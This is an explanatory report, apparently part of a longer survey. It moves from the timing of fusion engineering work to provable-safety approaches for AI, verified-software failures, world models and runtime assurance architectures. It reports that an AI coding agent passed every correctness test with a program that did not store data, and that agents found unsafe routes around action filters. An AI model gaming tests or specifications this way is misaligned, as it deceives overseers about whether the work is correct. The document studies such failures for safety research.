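IFMIF-DONES will cost about €800 million. If the chance of success were 10%, starting early would make sense only if avoiding the delay was worth more than €7.2 billion. At 50%, the threshold would fall to €800 million. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why waiting was easier to defend in the 1960s than later. UWMAK-I had to confine particles for 14 seconds, hundreds of thousands of times longer than B-3 had achieved. By 1999, according to Stacey, tokamaks were within a factor of 20 of the performance a reactor needed, though stellarators still needed a thousandfold improvement.

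Postponing the engineering work has probably not delayed any power plant so far. No magnetic machine has yet passed Q = 1, so even a perfect blanket would have had no plasma suitable for a power plant to surround. Critics who say the postponement has already delayed fusion power by decades would have to show that earlier engineering work would also have sped up plasma research.

If plasma researchers had given the fuel cycle more weight in the 1980s, they might have changed what they aimed for. The 1986 tritium study called for a burn efficiency above 5%, which depends on how the plasma is fuelled and how its exhaust is pumped. Researchers still disagree about what efficiency to expect, and only recently found that gas puffing at the plasma's edge could make the problem much worse. With different aims, they might have discovered this earlier. Lidsky's objection was broader, since he thought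 the engineering problems were a reason to choose a different fuel.

The greater harm from waiting may still be to come. The IFMIF-DONES neutron source will open at least 27 years after Europe and Japan began preparing its technology. A programme that waited for a successful plasma before starting on a neutron source could face a similar delay before it tested its first sample. Higher priority and steadier funding might shorten this delay, but some of the time goes into solving accelerator problems.

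The projects most worth starting early were therefore those that took longest and suited almost any design, above all a neutron source and tritium fuel cycle experiments. Researchers had good reason to begin both by the 1980s, when tokamaks were improving and the 1986 study had shown how narrow the fuel margin was. Full-size blankets and the machinery to replace them could reasonably wait until designers knew which plasma the blankets had to surround.

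## What do provable-safety programmes need besides proofs?

A provable-safety programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Its supporters doubt that testing can give enough confidence, because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before release, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, but only those that someone has described mathematically.

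### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues say a guarantee needs three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Formally, the AI system follows a policy π, a rule for choosing its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It gives a set because nobody may know the right probabilities. If the specification limits the chance of some harm, the guarantee is

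Pr(violation | π, e) ≤ δ, for every environment e that m allows.

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose it by collective deliberation.

For example, a delivery robot might move along a corridor at 1 metre per second and need half a second to stop. Its designers assume that people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, that the sensors always work, and that the brakes fail once in a million uses. These assumptions are the world model. The specification allows the moving robot to hit someone on at most one trip in 100,000.

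During half a second of braking, a person can cover 1 metre and the robot 0.25 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.3 metres, it can hit a person while moving only if the brakes fail. With at most ten stops per trip, the chance of such a collision is at most 10 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 100,000, per trip. The proof holds however people walk, as long as they stay below 2 metres per second, so it doesn't cover a child running at 4 metres per second.

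The designers could assume a top speed of 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter. The model would then be a sound overapproximation of human speed, meaning that its predictions may be vague but always include what really happens. But the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within about 7 metres, and it might never deliver anything in a busy corridor.

Doubts about the world model also weaken the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the assured probability falls to about 92% after a day and 35% after twelve days, even with a perfect proof.

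Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Some of the levels are:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a black-box simulator trained on data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
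| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: people judge whether the system is safe | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers know how much of the system's range they have not yet covered. Level 9 is a proven limit on the probability of failure, like the robot's. A long proof can be acceptable at level 9 because people only need to understand the program that checks it.

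A level 4 world model is formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which would take an immense amount of computation. One system can combine several levels. For example, engineers might model its sensors rigorously but assume only that the people around it will act within a wide range of behaviour.

### The earlier plan for proof-carrying code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put more emphasis on proofs. They wanted powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. George Necula had proposed the idea in the 1990s for much simpler guarantees. Secure hardware would enforce the rule, so a chip would not run code without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without one.

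They divided the work into four steps:

1. discover the algorithms and knowledge that the system needs;
2. write the specification;
3. generate code that meets it;
4. prove that the code does so.

Machine learning already did well at the first step. They wanted humans to keep control of the second, with help from AI, and called the third and fourth "the two really hard steps". They also expected that the finished code would generally not be a neural network, because language models' inner workings looked too messy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, would accept an uninterpretable system if the verifier could establish that its outputs were safe.

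Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic because they saw proving as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length, but a computer can check each one quickly. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, is only 300 lines of code. Splitting a proof into parts also makes the search much smaller. A string of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion possible values, while two separate strings of 20 have about two million between them.

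They argued that safety requires a proof in any case. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated, and a capable adversary may find out how. This argument works for a computer that the mathematics describes completely, but for a laboratory or a city, a missing proof might only mean that the description is incomplete.

Finding proofs was therefore a main problem in 2023, at least for these two authors. Sceptics focused on it too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argued that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. But it also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revised their theories. Goertzel's objection is to the world model, so better proof search would not answer it.

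### Proof search becomes cheap

In 2026, AI made proofs much easier to find. Mathematicians had begun translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and expected it to take years. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that its model Claude wrote a complete version in 11 days. Dozens of copies worked together with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

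Smaller projects need far less. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

Unlike those theorems, the Riemann hypothesis had not already been proved. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried and failed to prove it in the summer of 2026, but improved a known bound in the process. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

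The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- the Lean statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent programs accept the proof.

Computers did almost all the work for the last three checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour. The first check needed people who understood both Lean and number theory.

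People could trust the proof without understanding it. Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide, two days after the proof's release. The guide relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Proof checkers have improved as well. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported flaws in its kernel, the program that decides whether a proof is valid. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first.

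Even if proofs in mathematics become easy to produce, proofs about some AI systems may still be hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann warns that an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. An alternative is to train a second network to find a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that is lowest at the desired state and falls whenever the grid is in any other state. If such a function exists, the grid must settle into the desired state, and checking a proposed function is much easier than finding one. Someone still has to supply correct equations for the grid, because the search relies on them.

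### Why a theorem is easier to state than a safe outcome

Even mathematicians can misstate a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake.

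A statement that is too weak causes more trouble, because it may have a valid proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have thought it proved the main theorem.

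The Riemann hypothesis was easy to check in this respect. Its statement needs few definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement long before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit the proof.

Other statements are much longer. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports no one who claims to have checked all the definitions of the classification's exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that an AI system proved the theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list incomplete and the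 theorem false.

A safety proof does not show that its world model is accurate, and leaving out a way to cause harm makes the system easier to prove safe. If the delivery robot's designers assumed that people walk at no more than 1 metre per second, they could prove the robot safe even if it waited until someone was 0.8 metres away before braking. However, the proof would not cover people in a real corridor who walk faster than that.

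World models also need evidence from measurements, unlike mathematical definitions, which mathematicians can examine by reading and reasoning. Even after engineers compare a model with measurements, the world may change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A model based on the drivers' initial behaviour would then be wrong.

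Specifications raise a different problem. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI system may satisfy the substitute and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help here too, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different answers, though people would still have to decide which answer they wanted.

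They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Researchers disagree about whether such models can be accurate enough to support useful guarantees.

### How Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changed course

The largest test of these ideas in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, was a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper.

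*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a system that was easy to verify. A simpler backup controller would take over whenever verification of the main one failed. The guarantee had to cover an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, whereas ordinary tests cover a finite list of questions.

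The programme had three strands, each meant to answer a common objection. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. The second, on machine learning, would show that a provably safe controller could also perform well. The third would deploy one in a setting such as an electricity grid or a supply chain, to show that organisations would use it. Specification was therefore a publicly stated problem from the beginning.

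Dalrymple also hoped to change the politics of AI. Rival developers might agree to follow this route if it could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main stage of the machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation. Dalrymple explains the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. He had come to think the agency would probably find no applicant worth funding.

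The money went to the tools instead, and ARIA broadened them to cover software and hardware as well as physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology.

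ARIA later moved the applications strand to cybersecurity as well and dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives another reason for these changes. The strand was originally meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service, in the hope that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. According to the page, rapid progress had proved that hope wrong, and the need for secure software had become more urgent.

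Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he remains a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A small team may have to audit these for a large fleet of AI agents. Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and monitors that detect when a running system's surroundings no longer match its model.

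ARIA did not give the infeasibility of world models as one of its reasons. In the November interview, the agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Under the new thesis, it still aims to model power grids, medical devices and epidemics as the tools mature. Existing projects on physical systems continued to their planned end. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

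The move means that the programme will probably produce less evidence about such models before it ends in late 2027. Software is easier to describe than a supply chain. The world model for a firewall can allow for any sequence of data an attacker might send, so the designers don't have to predict what attackers will do. They still have to assume that the hardware works as described and that the attacker has no other way in.

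ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, and its open call for more requires machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each verified system.

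## What has gone wrong in systems that were proved correct?

Machine-checked proofs about working software have existed long enough for people to look for mistakes in that software. They have found errors in a proved compiler, proved data-storage systems and the security of Wi-Fi. As far as anyone knows, the theorems were true, and the errors lay in things the proofs did not cover.

### The specification gap and the model gap

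A *specification gap* is a difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. A *model gap* is a difference between the environment the proof assumes and the real one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to explain failures of AI coding agents, though it calls the specification gap a requirement gap.

In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving data. Its version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one on request. The written requirements did not include keeping the values users gave it, which was a specification gap. Real users store arbitrary values, so the predictable test data was a model gap. Better test data would have exposed the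 trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

Even a sound proof can't close either gap, because it takes the written requirements and the model as its starting points.

### Bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a precisely defined sense. The team spent more than eight months reading the code and running it under bad conditions, such as duplicated network messages and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

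| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that log entries were always complete, so a crash during a write could stop a server from restarting |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

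They found no bugs in the protocols (the rules by which the computers agree on the data), which were the main subject of the proofs. All 16 bugs therefore lay outside what the developers had proved, though one was a borderline case. A Verdi function generated from proved code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

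Many of the bugs in the connecting code arose where the real system differed from the model used in the proof. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could replace a new value with an older one, and a lost message could leave a server permanently out of date.

IronFleet's specification gap was harder to see because the code handled repeated requests correctly. Fonseca and colleagues switched that feature off by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also proved that under this specification a single operation could leave a counter at any value. Both sides accepted the mathematics but disagreed about whether the omission was a bug. The developers replied that they already knew about it and did not consider the handling of repeated requests part of the property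 they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code explaining the omission.

The worst tool failure combined two mistakes. IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, so it could not start. The build tool then misinterpreted the error message and reported that the program had passed. It would have reported the same for a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues showed that simple tests in which verification should fail were enough to detect both mistakes.

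The proofs did prevent a real problem. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found protocol bugs in all four. But these made up only 12 of the 555 reports, or about 2%, while 70% concerned storage and management tools. Proving only the protocols correct would have left almost all the reported bugs in place. The comparison with the proved systems is rough, since those were prototypes with fewer features and far fewer users.

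### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates programmers' code into processor instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, it was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams.

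CompCert, the only compiler in the study with a correctness proof, had six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out the limit on how large a number a certain instruction can hold, so the compiler sometimes produced instructions that the processor could not represent. The next tool in the chain rejected those instructions, so no faulty program resulted.

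CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the new version without finding a program it compiled incorrectly. In the middle stages, where compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, they found bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert.

Compilers are unusually easy to specify because the translated program must behave like the original, and both are written in languages that mathematicians can define. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), nobody can concisely state the correct behaviour of an operating system's core. The paper suggests this difference as one reason why the CompCert compiler took much less work to prove correct than an operating system's core.

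### Two sound proofs and an insecure Wi-Fi standard

When a phone or laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers analysed this handshake and concluded that it produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, other proofs established that the encryption itself is highly secure provided a number called a nonce never repeats under the same key.

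In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within range could break WPA2 without guessing the password. The standard distinguishes between deriving a key and installing it, which means starting to encrypt with it. Installing a key also resets its nonce, so if a device installed the same key again, as it would under some conditions, its nonces would repeat. The analysis of WPA2's handshake had established that the key was secret but left out installation. The encryption proofs assumed that nonces would not repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake would satisfy that assumption.

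Repairing the standard was also difficult. Its publisher, the engineering association IEEE, adopted a fix, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that got around it. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. They had to include key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode, and they allowed the attacker to exploit repeated nonces. They then proved that certain countermeasures block every attack possible in the model. The proof came fifteen years after the original analysis and three years after the attack, from which they had learned what the model needed to include.

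### seL4 and the helicopter

The strongest evidence for proved software comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). seL4 prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code required about 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more.

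seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers have not proved. The proofs assume that some 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, that the hardware works as described, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. That assumption is known to be false, because real processors can reveal information through how long operations take. The theorem remains valid for the channels in the model, but users have to deal with timing by other means.

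HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested whether seL4 and similar software could protect real vehicles. In 2013, professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles with full access to their code and documents. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the hackers could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

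Engineers then rebuilt the software so that seL4 separated flight-critical functions from less trusted ones, such as the camera. They left much of the less critical software unproved. In a later six-week trial, the hackers started with full control of the section containing the camera software, but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. Some subsystems failed, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

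The test was demanding, but it assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks during the hackers' trials. The developers had no proof that the helicopter as a whole was secure, and six weeks without a successful attack can't rule out a later one. The approach also depends on finding a property that separation alone can enforce. seL4 can stop faulty camera software from sending commands to the motors, but it can't check whether a permitted command is wise.

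### How much could cheaper proofs fix?

Some of these errors were in code that the developers could have proved correct with more effort. This was true of six of CompCert's eight wrong-code and processor-model bugs and up to 11 of the 16 in the storage systems, so easier proofs might have prevented as many as 17 of the 24. The seL4 developers believe they could in principle prove their remaining low-level and start-up code correct. AI has made this kind of work much more practical.

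But extending a proof to more of a system's code also requires a model of whatever that code depends on. Proving Chapar's connecting code would require a correct description of how the network loses and duplicates messages, and proving seL4's memory management would require a more detailed description of the processor. Each step replaces an assumption about software with one about the next layer down, until the remaining assumptions concern physical hardware. This is a gain when the hardware is well understood, because engineers can test a short list of assumptions more thoroughly than thousands of lines of code.

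More proving would not have supplied IronFleet's missing requirement. The developers had to decide first whether they wanted it.

### Can AI write the specifications?

AI could write both specifications and proofs, but the evidence that it does so reliably is weak. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and found that translations from ordinary language into formal languages are usually grammatical, so software accepts them, but often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into a language for planning problems had the correct meaning. A verifier could produce a valid proof from one of the wrong translations.

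These figures may not describe the best current models. The review covers work published since 2022, and its systematic search ended in May 2026. Dantas and colleagues also rate seven of their nine main findings at the lowest level of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas.

Accurate rules for single actions can still fail to specify what makes a whole task safe. In one study in the review, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

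AI-written specifications could also weaken one of the main benefits of verification. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component fails only if the code contains a mistake and a matching error in the specification or verifier hides it. Suppose the code has a serious mistake one time in ten, and the specification independently misses it one time in a hundred. The combined risk is then one in a thousand. If one AI model writes both the code and the specification and misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in each, and the combined risk could approach one in ten.

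Developers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet. Their tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find a change that disabled the protection against repeated requests but still passed verification. They also recommend that someone other than the specification's author write its tests. AI could reduce the work required for both kinds of check, but a person must still decide whether a change that passes is harmful.

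### From software to AI in the physical world

These cases support the modest claim that a proof can make a narrow, well-defined property very reliable. Separation is a good example because it holds whatever the untrusted program does. An AI agent could run inside such a boundary without anyone having to predict its behaviour, provided the hardware assumptions hold and the permitted channels are safe.

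The cases do not provide a failure rate for proved AI systems. They cover a handful of programs, most of them chosen by researchers who were looking for bugs, and nobody knows how many bugs the researchers missed. Even the helicopter trials mainly tested whether attackers could take over the software. In the last phase, engineers added a proved module to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Its proof covers the calculation, but the helicopter would still need accurate information about its position.

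AI systems may also find gaps more often than ordinary software does. Verdi crashed only when a particular fault happened to occur, but a coding agent tries many solutions and keeps the one that scores best. If the highest-scoring solution exploits a missing requirement, the agent will tend to find it, as it did with the program that stored nothing.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People often find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to state a rule against it, and they learn what they want by seeing a system work. A company might not realise that it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent has paid one. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose using evidence from deployment to keep revising the requirements and the model. Developers improved CompCert and Wi-Fi in much this way after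 other people found flaws in them. The method suits errors that people can notice and reverse, but it offers much less protection if an AI system's first failure causes irreversible harm.

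## Can a world model be good enough to support a guarantee?

Many of the bugs around formally verified software appeared where it interacted with a network, disk or processor that behaved differently from the model. An AI system running a power grid or a laboratory would have a much messier environment. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can describe such an environment well enough for a proof to be useful.

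Andrew Dickson set out five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that supporters of formal verification promise too much, though he likes it as one method among several. Nora Ammann, who now directs Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the approach deserves serious investment but did not claim that it is sure to succeed.

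### A room that must stay below 50 degrees

Ammann uses a temperature limit of 50 degrees as an illustration, and a fuller version of it shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a room for drying timber must stay below 50 degrees, and the timber dries properly only if the controller aims for at least 40. Every ten minutes, the controller measures the temperature T and chooses a setting that should change it by h. Sunshine and machinery add a disturbance w:

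next temperature = T + h + w

The world model is the assumption that w never exceeds some bound W. The verifier accepts a setting only if

T + h + W < 50.

Suppose the engineers set W at 2 degrees. A controller that aims for 47 degrees passes, because 47 + 2 is 49. If sun and machinery together add 5 degrees, the room reaches 52. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about w was false.

The engineers could choose W = 30 instead. That bound is sound, because no real disturbance exceeds it, but the verifier would reject any target of 20 degrees or more. The guarantee would be true but vacuous, because no useful controller could meet it.

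A bound of 6 degrees would be both sound and useful, since it allows targets just below 44. In general, the engineers need

largest real disturbance ≤ W < 10 degrees,

where 10 is the gap between the lowest useful target and the limit. If real disturbances could reach 10 degrees, no sound model would let a useful controller pass, however good the verifier was. Much of the dispute is about how many real systems leave a gap like this, and whether engineers could know that their bound fell inside it.

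### Proofs about models

Dickson first objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

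Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but she argues that the model can be vague as long as it is a sound overapproximation, like the 6-degree bound, which holds without anyone predicting the weather. She also rejects Dickson's choice between perfect certainty and rough estimates. A proof can establish that the chance of exceeding a limit is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows that an estimate will approach the right answer with more computing, but not how close the estimate is now.

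Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that it was "risible" to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful. He called the research agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and projects that should test it were under way.

Hatfield-Dodds had already offered to bet against one such demonstration. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists possible projects, including a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He offered to bet that nobody would try to make one, or that the lock would fail in design, in manufacture or by being pickable. The discussion soon turned to what counts as picking a lock, and whether that included a robot arm taking the key from his pocket.

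In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro defended physical models by pointing to the world's five million bridges. Engineers build them from equations and tables whose limits they know, and collapses are rare. A commenter objected that these rules work because the builders want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit the cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why proofs should cover every action a specified class of attacker could take.

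The commenter's objection matters for AI because a capable controller also searches for unusual solutions. The timber room's engineers might measure disturbances for years and never see more than 5 degrees. A controller rewarded for fast drying might then discover that reversing a fan draws in hot exhaust air and adds 12 degrees, which breaks the 6-degree bound because that bound held only for the ways people had used the room.

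### Incomplete data and the level of detail

Dickson also argues that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting state, which is rarely available. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. If the thermometer in the timber room could be wrong by 1 degree, the engineers can lower the target by 1 degree without knowing how the air is moving. This works when small errors stay small. Ammann accepts that her approach suits systems that scientists understand well and that are not mainly chaotic.

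She also argues that a model can often leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The team represented this contact with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But, as Ammann notes, nobody had proved a limit on the error of this simplification, and a guarantee would need one.

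Choosing a world model's level of detail is difficult too. In 2024, a container ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. It is impossible to model the generator particle by particle, and a proof based on a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources in diagrams never fail. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every failure but can make failures less likely and less harmful, for example with an anchor that drops when the ship's systems stop working.

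More generally, Omohundro wants engineers to design systems whose safety is easy to prove. The timber room could have a heater too weak to raise it more than 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. If the outdoor temperature never exceeds 22 degrees, the room can't exceed 42 degrees, or 47 with a disturbance of 5, whatever the software does. But in winter the room would be too cold to dry timber.

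### Looking only a few steps ahead

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to hold only approximately and for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough if the system keeps renewing its guarantee. In the timber room, two disturbances of 6 degrees could add up to 12 degrees, so a setting fixed for twenty minutes would fail the check at any useful temperature. A controller that measures again after ten minutes has to allow for only one disturbance.

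Each step must also leave a way back to safety. Engineers have long handled this with the simplex architecture, which pairs an unproved high-performance controller with a simpler backup and a switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

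Ammann points to a newer version, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In this version, even the backup controller needs no proof. Applied to the timber room, it would work like this:

1. The main controller proposes its next setting.
2. A second program adds a plan for what to do afterwards, such as turning the heater off and opening the vents.
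3. A decision module checks whether the whole plan keeps the room below 50 degrees under every disturbance the model allows, now and indefinitely.
4. If it does, the module stores the plan and carries out its first step. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers do.

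Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial, because a module that rejected every new plan would be safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, that the main controller keeps control if it never makes a move from which the system can't recover, the second program always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. In one simulation, neural networks flying a group of F-16s caused a collision. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

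The theorem removes the need to trust the controllers, but the decision module still needs an accurate model with a correct bound on disturbances. If W were set at 2 degrees, the module would approve a target of 47, and a disturbance of 5 degrees would then overheat the room.

### What a monitor can catch

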